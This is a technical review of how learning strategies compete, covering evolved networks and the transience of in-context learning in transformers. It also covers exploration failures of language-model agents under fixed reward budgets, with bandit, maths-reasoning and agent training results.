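Animals rarely know when their circumstances will change. If the noise-free bandit has the same chance of changing after every round, an agent should try the uncertain arm when changes come more than about 13 rounds apart on average, which is almost the same threshold as for a known lifetime. Jackson's algorithms grow more cautious with age, but this agent has no reason to, because the expected time until the next change never shrinks.

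### Networks that evolve to learn faster

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) comes closer to biology by evolving the weights a network starts with, then training it by gradient descent. In each generation, networks train for a limited time and are selected for how well they perform afterwards. Their offspring inherit the parents' initial weights with small random changes, so they don't directly inherit anything the parents learned.

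The task was to associate items such as a canary with their attributes. A network that had not evolved needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach the target accuracy, while networks evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. Before training, the evolved networks performed no better than networks had at the start of evolution, so evolution had made them faster learners without giving them the answers.

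These networks reached the same target as the slower ones, which counts against the idea that selecting for speed must lower the final level. But every generation faced the same task, and the experiment compared only how long the networks took to reach one fixed level of accuracy, so it doesn't show which would do best after much longer training or on a new task. The total effort was also far greater, since each of the 4,000 generations included its own rounds of practice.

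The researchers count the result as support for the Baldwin effect, in which learning within a lifetime changes the course of evolution. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) explains the usual mechanism. An individual that can learn a useful behaviour survives without inheriting it, and genes that bring its offspring closer to that behaviour then gain an advantage. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this in 1987 with a problem in which only one exact combination of genes was any good. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) describes how learning allowed individuals in their simulation with nearly the right genes to find the solution during their lives, so selection could favour nearly correct combinations as well as the exact one.

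According to *Personality Requires Struggle*, earlier work found that learning can speed up or slow down evolution, depending on how stable the environment is. *Neuroevolution Arena* adds that assigning some layers of a network to evolution and others to learning isn't enough to demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

Selection among many learners could also help with Norman and Clune's trap. A single network that has stopped exploring stays stuck, but one of their five RL² runs found a better strategy. If those five had belonged to a population whose members reproduced in proportion to their reward, the exploring type would have made up a growing share of it.

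## Which strategy a network learns first and which it keeps

Evolution and meta-training both score a learner over its lifetime and then start a new one. In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts the weights of a single network, such as a language model, from their random starting values until the run ends. But several strategies can form inside that network, and a later one can replace an earlier one.

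### Does gradient descent select learning rules?

Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that AI training differs too much from evolution for the comparison to be useful. He disputes the forecast that AI abilities will jump suddenly, as human abilities did. He estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Evolution then makes one small change to the genes, and what the individual learned is lost unless culture passes it on. AI developers put most of their compute into a single large run, rather than training a learner for billions of steps, deleting it and slightly adjusting its successor.

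If gradient descent corresponds to learning within one life, the closest counterpart to evolution is developers' choice of training settings. Pope notes that they often choose these settings using much smaller models. He also doubts that compute-heavy inner loops are worthwhile. One well-known meta-learning method used 10 to 40 times more compute on its inner loop than on its outer one, but later researchers removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

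*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that an inner learner can arise without anyone intending it, and that it does not need billions of times more optimisation than the outer process as long as it is better at the relevant task.

In-context learning (ICL) is such an inner learner, and it does restart. A language model normally begins each training text with no memory of the previous one except what is in its weights. The loss includes errors throughout the text, so a network that picks up a pattern after five examples gets a lower loss than one that needs 50. Gradient descent therefore favours quick adaptation within a text, but only over the length of that text. Pope's objection holds for the slower learning in the weights, because nobody restarts it and the loss doesn't measure how quickly the weights will learn later.

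### Two meanings of "fast"

A strategy can be called fast because the network learns it early in training, or because it needs only a few examples to adapt to a new input. These two senses are easy to confuse because in-context learning (ICL) is often fast in both.

Suppose a network trains on draws from two urns, one with 90% red balls and one with 10%, and has to predict the next ball. It could memorise the share of red balls in each urn and use the draws to work out which urn they came from. Or it could estimate the share from the draws alone, assuming at first that every share is equally likely.

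After two red balls, the memorising strategy predicts red with 89% probability and the estimating strategy with 75%. If the urn is 90% red, the estimate takes an average of 78 draws to reach 89%. The memorising strategy therefore adapts much faster to a familiar urn. But given a new urn with 60% red balls, it soon settles on predicting red with 90% probability, while the estimate approaches 60%.

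Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that networks can learn the strategy that adapts more slowly first. They trained networks to predict sequences from a fixed set of sources. A network needs a shorter sequence to recognise a known source than to estimate its statistics, but when there are many sources to remember, it learns to estimate before it learns to recognise.

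The order also varies between tasks. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, trained networks to predict points on a sine wave from ten examples. Under some conditions, the networks first learned a typical wave and largely ignored the examples, so their first strategy hardly adapted. With handwritten characters, they first copied a label from the prompt, a strategy that is quick to learn and adapts quickly.

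### When in-context learning fades

In 2023 Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that a transformer's in-context learning can disappear if training continues long enough. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), using a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network has two layers of attention heads, components that let one position in the input draw information from others.

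Each input contains two pictures of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third picture to label. The third shows the same character as one of the first two, usually in a different drawing. There are 12,800 characters, and each keeps its label throughout training. The network can therefore copy the label from the matching picture, which is in-context learning (ICL), or remember each character's label, which is in-weights learning (IWL).

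Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt to see which strategy dominated. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, as expected from in-context learning (ICL). Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the balance between them gradually shifted. By the end, the network gave the label it had learned in training.

Singh and colleagues call the later strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), as distinct from pure IWL. The network has stored which label goes with which character, but can use that knowledge only to choose among the labels in the prompt. If the right label is missing from the prompt, the network does barely better than chance. If the right label is there but attached to the wrong picture, the network chooses it over the other label 98.7% of the time.

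### How the two strategies help each other

The two strategies share the second layer of the network, which finds a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. The first layer determines what information each label carries. Under ICL, it adds information about the picture before the label, so the second layer can find the label whose picture matches the third one. Under CIWL, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe that these heads convert the label into a typical image of its character, but could not verify this directly.

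To test whether the strategies share the second layer, the researchers put that layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network. After an initial plateau in training, the combined network behaved like the original at every stage, including when ICL was dominant. The change of strategy must therefore come almost entirely from the first layer.

Singh and colleagues then trained networks on data with labels reshuffled for every sequence. Training stalled on a long plateau, even though ICL was the only strategy that could work. ICL developed quickly when they supplied a finished second layer from a network that had ended up with CIWL.

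That second layer came from a network that had used ICL earlier, and this might have shaped the layer. A stricter test used a second layer from a network whose training data only ever allowed CIWL. This layer still helped, but only when it was taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences. Singh and colleagues also moved partly trained CIWL networks to the standard data. The networks developed ICL for a while if they were moved early, but never if they were moved late.

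ICL therefore appears early partly because the network is developing CIWL. In O'Connor's model, quick and slow learning rules are separate types, and one spreads as the other declines. In the network, the slow strategy (CIWL) supplies a part that the quick one (ICL) needs, and later replaces it.

### A mathematical model of the race

Singh and colleagues reproduce these dynamics with four vectors, a, b, c and d, which gradient descent moves towards target values a\*, b\*, c\* and d\*. ICL depends on a, b and c, while CIWL depends on d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c stand for the second layer, and a and d stand for the two possible roles of the first. The errors of the two strategies are

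E_ICL = ‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖²

E_CIWL = ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖²,

and the loss is

(E_ICL + μ) × E_CIWL + λ‖a⊗d‖².

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so if one part of a strategy is missing, the other parts have no effect. Multiplying the two errors lets either strategy reduce the loss by itself. The last term penalises having both a and d, because the first layer can't fully perform both roles.

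The constant μ gives CIWL its long-run advantage. Even if ICL is perfect, the loss is still μ × E_CIWL, so learning CIWL would reduce it further. In the simulation, μ and λ are both 0.1. CIWL is slower to learn because the vector d has 160 entries, while the others have 20 each. The ICL error falls first, as a, b and c approach their targets. Then d approaches its target too, and the penalty drives the vector a back to zero.

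If μ is zero, perfect ICL already brings the loss to zero, so there is no pressure to learn CIWL. This suggested a way to make ICL last. On the standard data, ICL has to match two different drawings of a character, whereas CIWL relies on a label that never changes. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the two drawings identical, and ICL persisted.

The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer, where ICL then showed no sign of declining. This comparison is less decisive because ICL had only partly faded by the end of the unmodified run. Still, the result fits both Harley's view and O'Connor's. Once training was long enough, a small long-run advantage determined which strategy the network kept, and without that advantage the network kept whichever strategy it had learned first.

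### Trading loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a formula for when one strategy replaces another. They trained transformers on a fixed set of D tasks, such as D urns, and compared their predictions with those of two ideal strategies, like the two in the urn example. The memorising strategy assumes the current task is one of the D training tasks, while the generalising strategy assumes it could be any task from the wider distribution the training tasks came from. Both strategies use the examples in the prompt, so "memorising" here means remembering the training tasks.

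Wurgaft and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. After N training steps, the log of the ratio between the memorising and generalising weights is

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α determine how quickly evidence from training accumulates. The memorising strategy's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

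The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which combines an initial preference for simple strategies with the evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues measure a strategy's complexity by compressing its code and data as far as they can and raising the compressed size to a power β. They multiply the difference in complexity between the two strategies by log 2 to get ΔK. The evidence grows more slowly than N because a network's loss falls more and more slowly as training continues.

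For illustration, suppose α is 0.5, γΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10.

| Training steps N | η | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5.0 | 0.7% |
| 5,000 | −2.9 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 20,000 | 4.1 | 98% |

The network spends thousands of steps generalising, although memorising would give a lower loss throughout, and then switches fairly quickly. The switch comes when η is zero, at

N\* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α)).

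With α at 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty or halving the loss advantage makes the switch take four times as long. Adding tasks raises the penalty, because there are more of them to store, and reduces the advantage, because they cover the wider distribution more fully. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predict that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks, and their results are broadly consistent with this. With enough tasks, the loss advantage could become so small that the network keeps generalising for any realistic length of training.

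The formula also helps with the dispute over selection. Under the replicator equation, the log of the ratio between two types' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference in their growth rates. Here η changes at a rate of γ(1 − α)N^(−α)ΔL, so lower loss corresponds to higher payoff, and complexity determines only the starting shares. The factor N^(−α) slows the process over time, much as Herrnstein learning slows when its urn fills. In this limited sense, gradient descent selects between strategies without restarting any learner.

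Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants in each setting, using networks from 11 training runs, and their formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs. In a regression task, it explained 97% of the variation on average. But researchers have to specify the two candidate strategies in advance, and the tests cover only sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues also assume a link between how well a strategy compresses and how hard it is for a transformer to learn, and they call this assumption a crucial limitation.

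### Stable environments and reliable cues

A prompt is useful only if its information is accurate, and stored knowledge only if it stays true. Ku and colleagues vary these conditions separately, calling them cue reliability and environmental stability. They borrow both concepts from biologists' work on when animals should adapt within a lifetime.

In their version of the character task, there are 1,623 characters with labels of 0 or 1. Each label has a fixed chance of flipping after every training step. The prompt includes a picture of the query's character, but its label is correct only with probability ρ. In the sine-wave task, noise makes the ten examples less reliable, and the wave's height and phase, θ, change at each step according to

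θₜ = αθₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θ̃ₜ,

where θ̃ₜ is a fresh random draw. When α is 0, every step brings an unrelated wave, and when α is 1, the wave never changes.

After 50,000 steps, networks in changing environments with reliable prompts relied on ICL, and those in stable environments mostly relied on IWL. For characters, prompt reliability mattered most until stability was very high. At a stability of 0.95, a label lasts about 40 steps on average. With 128 queries per step spread evenly over the characters, each character is queried only about three times before its label flips, so memorizing labels helps little.

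The two tasks differ in which strategy networks learn first. With stable character labels, networks began with ICL and moved towards IWL. Ku and colleagues compare this to genetic assimilation, in which a trait that once needed an environmental trigger becomes inherited. In a classic experiment, C. H. Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to heat, which changed the wing veins of some of them. After he repeatedly bred from the affected flies, the change appeared without the heat.

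In the sine-wave task with a stability of 0.8, networks instead began with IWL and moved to ICL. Ku and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard each strategy is to learn. Remembering labels for 1,623 characters takes a lot of training, while copying a label from a matching picture is relatively easy for a transformer. For sine waves, one typical wave is easy to store, but working out a new wave from ten points takes a complicated calculation.

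They score each strategy by adding up the loss over a whole training run in an environment where only that strategy works. A slow start raises this total, just as it lowers an average payoff over a fixed horizon. In both tasks, the network started with the strategy that had the lower total, which was in-context learning (ICL) for characters and in-weights learning (IWL) for sine waves.

The sine-wave result is partly due to how Ku and colleagues vary stability. Their formula makes successive waves more alike, but it also pulls all the waves towards the average. At a stability of 0.8, the waves' height and phase vary only a third as much as the fresh draws, so a single stored wave is a reasonable guess.

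Their best evidence that it matters how much training a strategy needs comes from changing the character task. They reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which cuts the average number of random queries needed to see every character at least once from about 13,000 to about 520. The network relied mainly on ICL throughout training with all 1,623 characters, but with 100 it began with IWL and later switched to ICL.

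The later switch makes sense if the weights were slow to follow changes. Labels lasted 2,000 steps on average in this test, and the prompt was wrong 5% of the time. A network that took more than about 100 steps to relearn a flipped label would therefore be wrong more often than the prompt. The learning rate also fell over the run, which probably slowed relearning towards the end.

One result doesn't fit the biological comparison. When the prompt was always right, networks kept using ICL for characters even if the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues suggest that ICL may take almost no effort to maintain, or that IWL is too hard to acquire. The run may also have been too short. It covered 6.4 million sequences, whereas the handover in Singh's network lasted until about 20 million, although the networks and training settings differ.

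Ku and colleagues say that an account based on the best long-run strategy, such as Wurgaft's, cannot easily explain these changes during training. That seems too harsh, since Wurgaft's formula includes training time and favours the simpler strategy early in training. If storing a wave is simpler but using the examples gives a lower loss, the formula predicts a move from IWL to ICL.

### Early leads and limited memory

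Gibson and colleagues study which circuits carry out each strategy. Their data come from K Markov chains, each moving between ten states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. The network is given a sequence from one chain and predicts the next state.

All networks start by counting how often each state occurs in the sequence. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorise them. With more chains, they suddenly learn to use the pattern of which state follows which, and this works even for chains they have never seen. If training continues, they may still switch to memorising.

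The sudden improvement comes from an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what followed them. Each layer contains half of the circuit, and neither half helps much without the other. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time while weak regularities in the data slowly improve both halves.

Memorising uses the same first layer, which records the previous state, but the second layer averages over the whole sequence to identify the chain. In Singh's network, the first layer changes and the second stays much the same. Related strategies may therefore often share part of a circuit, but which part depends on the task.

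To explain the threshold of 94 chains, Gibson and colleagues suppose that the network's prediction is a mixture of two circuits' predictions. The circuit that currently predicts better gains weight in the mixture and then receives larger updates, while the other circuit's updates shrink. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have predicted better.

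Two experiments support the idea of a race. Slowing the growth of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and giving the network the identity of each chain, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. But these experiments don't show that an early lead makes a network keep a worse strategy permanently. Below the threshold, memorising is both quicker to learn and better on the training data. Somewhat above it, the network generalises first but eventually switches to memorising.

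Gibson and colleagues also expect a second threshold, at roughly 7,000 chains, above which the network can't store enough to make memorising worthwhile and keeps generalising indefinitely. They extrapolate this from how long generalisation lasts, which increases with the number of chains, K, roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)². By that rule, generalisation lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. A separate estimate of the limit, based on the fraction of chains that networks memorise, is about 5,000.

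### What stopping early would select

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later abruptly learns to generalise, which is the reverse of the order in the chain experiments. Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic datasets. Ku and colleagues see a parallel in the late arrival of ICL in their sine-wave task. A network that already fits all its training examples has little training loss left to reduce, so a lower loss alone is unlikely to explain the later switch to generalising. Other researchers have tried to explain it by how efficiently different circuits use the network's weights.

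A network stopped early would keep whichever strategy it had acquired by then:

| Case | Stopped early | Trained for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Singh's characters, different drawings | ICL | CIWL |
| Singh's characters, identical drawings | ICL | ICL |
| Ku's 1,623 characters, fixed labels, imperfect prompts | ICL | Mostly IWL |
| Ku's 100 characters, slowly changing labels | IWL | ICL |
| Ku's sine waves, medium stability, reliable prompts | IWL | ICL |
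| Gibson's chains, between the two thresholds | Generalising | Memorising |
| Grokking | Memorising | Generalising |

Early stopping favours strategies that are easy to learn, which may or may not work on new cases. In Singh's character task, stopping early preserves the network's ability to use new labels, while in grokking it leaves a network that has only memorised. The exact stopping point also matters. If training stopped at the first plateau, Gibson's network would only count states, and a developer seeing the flat loss curve might well think that training had finished.

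The measure a developer uses to decide when to stop training can also affect which strategy the network keeps. In Gibson's middle range, the loss on familiar chains keeps falling as the network starts to memorise, so a developer who tracks only that loss would keep training. A developer who tests the network on new chains would have reason to stop before the switch.

It is unclear how a network's size affects the timing. ICL faded much more slowly in Singh's 12-layer transformer than in the two-layer one, which suggests that training is more likely to end before the switch in a large network. But the larger transformer's prompts also contained eight labelled examples instead of two, so its size may not be the reason. Wurgaft and colleagues kept the task the same while varying the width of a network's internal layers, and found that wider networks were more likely to memorise.

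## Language-model agents rewarded within a fixed budget

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at tasks such as maths problems, and training makes whatever it wrote in the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt has a fixed budget of tokens, turns or tries. An attempt that would have succeeded just past the limit gets no reward.

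The budget corresponds to the lifetime in meta-training, so a short reward horizon could explain why language models often settle on an option too early. The models may instead be following patterns from pretraining text that have nothing to do with the reward. Optimisation may also fail, as it did in Norman and Clune's bandit, where exploring would have earned more but RL² rarely learned to explore.

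### Poor exploration without training on the task

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems described in text. In the harder version, the best of five arms paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped choosing the best arm in more than 60% of 500-round runs, usually after only a handful of tries. The only combination of model and prompt that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of each arm's results and an instruction to reason before answering.

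Those models date from 2023, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) gave models a fixed number of queries to find the highest reward in a hidden environment. In one task, some branches of a tree start with high rewards and then level off, while others start low and end higher. With 60 queries, GPT-5 reached 77% of the best possible reward, and a program of a few lines reached 97%. The small model Qwen3-4B reached 95%, so larger models didn't always do better.

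The models knew their budget, and only the best reward they found counted, so a poor guess used up a query but didn't lower the score. Dividing the same budget among separate attempts improved the results, even though the researchers prove that this can't beat the best single attempt on these tasks. This means settling early was not a sensible response to the budget, and the tendency must come from the models' earlier training.

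*Semantic Bandits* (2026) tests for pretraining habits by changing only the names of the arms. It reports regret after nine turns with three arms, on a scale from 0 to 1. With helpful names, Qwen3-32B's regret was at most 0.03. With misleading names, it was between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the scenario. When OLMo-3.1-32B chose between misleadingly named items of clothing, it tried only one and its regret was 1. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all the options under either set of names, and its regret rose much less when the names were misleading. Trusting a name is reasonable at first, but a good learner would stop after poor results. The number of turns was the same throughout, so the horizon can't explain the difference.

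*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) tests newer models on finding the best option from noisy measurements. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both ended about 1.1 points below the best available option. Sol lost 0.93 points by failing to find better options and 0.16 by choosing badly among those it had found. Gemini lost 0.70 and 0.38 in the same ways, so it explored more but gained almost nothing overall. Both models ran at their lowest reasoning setting and might do better at a higher one.

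### Training on bandits of 50 rounds

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They compared them with UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard bandit rule that tries every arm once and then picks the arm with the highest value of

Q + C√(ln t / N),

where Q is the arm's average reward, N is how often the agent has tried it, t is the round and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for arms the agent has tried less often.

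They found three kinds of failure:

- **Greediness.** The models favoured the best arm they had tried and soon stopped trying new ones. With ten arms and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the larger two tried 65%.
- **Frequency bias.** After seeing an action many times in its context, the smallest model repeated it up to 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but was still greedy.
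- **A gap between knowing and doing.** When told to calculate the UCB values, the largest model identified the right arm 87% of the time. But even after a correct calculation, it took the best arm it had already tried about 60% of the time and the arm that UCB recommends only 21% of the time.

Schmied and colleagues suggest that frequency bias comes from pretraining. Reinforcement learning reduced it in the smallest model. When the context contained few repetitions, the model chose the most frequent action 70% of the time before training and 35% after. The bias remained strong when there were many repetitions. Training also lowered regret and increased the share of arms the model tried by 12%.

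With ten arms, UCB had lower regret than the model over the same 50 rounds, so exploring was worthwhile and the reward horizon doesn't explain the model's remaining greediness. An extra reward for trying new arms raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%, and training on examples of UCB's choices brought regret close to UCB's. The model could evidently carry out a better strategy, but training with ordinary reward didn't produce it. With 20 arms, however, the two larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds even without training. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short test, but a greedy rule may be better over so few rounds.

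They also trained the smallest model to play tic-tac-toe. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 means winning every game. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing on average. Neither opponent was learning, so the experiment doesn't test whether a language model can influence another learner.

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models on five-armed bandits of 50 rounds, then ran them for 300 rounds to test how they behave beyond the training horizon. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

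| Agent | Average reward, 50 rounds | Average reward, 300 rounds | Never chose the best arm after round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0% |
| Trained on the bandit's rewards | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.6% |
| Trained to match UCB's choices | 0.92 | 1.05 | 7.8% |
| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 3.1% |
| Purely greedy rule | 0.91 | 1.01 | 25% |

Over the 50-round training horizon, the greedy rule earned as much as UCB, so there was little reason to prefer UCB's more careful exploration. The trained models were still well ahead of the untrained one at round 300, although they abandoned the best arm more often. There were only 64 runs, so 7.8% is five runs, compared with two for UCB.

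The model trained to match UCB learned a slightly different formula, in which ln(N + 1) replaces ln t. With C at 0.5, UCB gives an arm tried twice a bonus of 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300, so it eventually tries the arm again. Under the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.37 until the model tries the arm again, which it may never do.

A short reward horizon is an unlikely cause, because this model received a reward after every choice that matched UCB's. Chen and colleagues point out that after the early rounds, UCB mostly picks the arm with the highest average. A model that always picks that arm gets nearly all the reward, and the rare exploratory choices have little influence on training. Earlier in training, the model had written the correct formula but made arithmetic mistakes, which looks like failed optimisation.

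### Regret over a token budget

A model that reasons before answering also has to choose between continuing with one approach and trying another. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, treat the reasoning as a series of episodes, separated by words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Let Jⱼ be the chance of a correct answer if the model had to stop after episode j, and Jⱼ\* the best achievable chance with that many episodes. The cumulative regret over k episodes is

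(J₁\* − J₁) + (J₂\* − J₂) + … + (Jₖ\* − Jₖ).

Because the budget is measured in tokens, the researchers calculate regret over tokens as well as over episodes. In both versions, a model has low regret if it would do well no matter when the budget ran out.

Suppose two pieces of reasoning start with a 20% chance of success and both reach the right answer after three episodes. Regret here is relative to a model that is always right.

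| Reasoning | Chance after episode 1 | After episode 2 | After episode 3 | Reward for the final answer | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 50% | 80% | 100% | 1 | 0.7 |
| Late success | 20% | 20% | 100% | 1 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so it strengthens every episode in both cases, including two that achieved nothing. The method of Qu and colleagues adds a bonus for progress, Jⱼ − Jⱼ₋₁. The steady reasoning earns bonuses of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, while the other earns 0, 0 and 0.8. Both sets total 0.8, so the bonus matters because it identifies the episodes that helped. The method gives no bonus to an episode that becomes useful only after a later one. First-Explore has the same weakness, but in this method the final reward can still give the episode credit.

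Qu and colleagues first examined a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On problems where it used more than 40 episodes, its accuracy didn't rise steadily and sometimes fell. Stopping after fewer episodes and taking a majority vote among several answers was more accurate.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a budget of 16,000 tokens. Its average score on five maths tests rose from 44.9% to 46.0% with reward for the final answer alone, and to 47.1% with the progress bonus. On another model of the same size, the bonus also gave the lowest regret at budgets up to 32,000 tokens. A penalty for length lowered that model's average from 54.5% to 50.8%, so a reward for finishing early can make a model settle on an answer too soon. The gains from the bonus are small. The researchers also left a 7-billion-parameter model out of the reinforcement learning tests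 because of the computing power required.

### Improving beyond the training budget

In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on easy maths problems with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens and tested them with up to 32,000. The model with the smallest training budget did best when tested at 4,000 tokens but gained nothing between 8,000 and 32,000, and often stopped early with a wrong answer. It had received no reward in training for attempts that needed more than 4,000 tokens, which makes this the clearest evidence here for the reward horizon.

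A longer horizon didn't always help, though. When both models were given 16,000 tokens, the one trained at that budget did worse than the one trained at 8,000. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to noisier training updates on long attempts, which is a failure of optimisation.

The model's existing skills matter too, because extra attempts help only if it can identify a right answer. If each attempt fails 80% of the time and the model checks its answers perfectly, it has an 11% chance of failing after ten attempts and a 1% chance after 20.

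Setlur and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.2 3B could keep improving beyond its training budget. In a game of combining numbers to reach a target, the model was better at checking answers than at finding them, and after reinforcement learning it kept improving at budgets 8 to 16 times its training budget. In multiplication, where it rarely checked its work, using 16 times as many tokens improved accuracy by at most 2%. After they taught it to check multiplication and repeated the reinforcement learning, it continued to improve beyond the training budget. Both multiplication runs used the same task and reward, so the difference came from what the model could do before reinforcement learning.

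Penalising a failed attempt lowers the probability of everything in it, including the decision to stop, so a model that can check its answers learns to continue. When the researchers removed the penalty, the number of checks levelled off.

The final recipe starts with easy problems at 8,000 tokens and moves to harder ones at 16,000. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, from 35.5% to 43.8%. The model continued to improve up to 32,000 tokens.

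*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) found that raising the training budget above 256 tokens did not clearly improve results on familiar kinds of maths problem but steadily improved them on unfamiliar ones, even when every model could use 4,096 tokens in the test. A developer who tested only familiar problems would therefore have no reason to use a larger training budget. Because long training runs are expensive and hard to optimise, *Reasoning Cache* (2026) instead changes how the model generates its reasoning, so that it stays close to its training conditions even during a long answer.

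### Rewarding what an attempt reveals

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, extended the reward horizon across attempts. An agent gets up to three attempts at a task and can use what it learned from earlier ones. If gₙ is the reward within attempt n, training credits the start of that attempt with

gₙ + γgₙ₊₁ + γ²gₙ₊₂ + …,

where γ is 0.6. Setting γ to zero leaves only the reward from the current attempt, as in ordinary training.

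Suppose a direct attempt succeeds 30% of the time, while an exploratory attempt always fails but raises the next attempt's chance of success to 80%. Ordinary training gives the direct attempt an expected reward of 0.3 and the exploratory one 0. With two attempts and a discount factor γ of 0.6, trying directly both times is worth 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 ≈ 0.43, and exploring first is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

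Qwen3-4B trained with the method had a higher success rate than with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 11 percentage points on the puzzle Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping task. Both methods used the same number of attempts per training update. But the new method also trained the agent to write reflections on its failures, so the longer horizon may account for only part of the gain.

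*Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents a chance to explore before starting a task. Agents trained only on task success gained little from this in most cases, and some did worse. Agents rewarded for exploring in one-sixth of their training attempts did consistently better with the exploration phase.

Longer horizons can also leave training with few useful examples. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026), only about 0.2% of attempts were usable for training when reward depended on the final outcome alone, compared with about 95% under the paper's proposed method. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) had agents state a strategy in words before acting, which made their attempts more varied. The agents then learned tasks that had been too hard for the original model.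 More varied attempts give training more chances of success, so this result also suggests that optimisation is a cause of poor exploration.

Most of these training experiments used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether their results hold for the largest models. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examines frontier agents as they train other language models. Each agent committed to its usual strategy before it had any experimental results, and extra reasoning only refined that strategy. With the same budget, agents got better results when a single instruction partway through told them to switch strategies than when they were left to continue. The agents therefore had the time and ability to do better, but didn't switch on their own. The experiment doesn't show whether pretraining or later reinforcement learning produced this habit.
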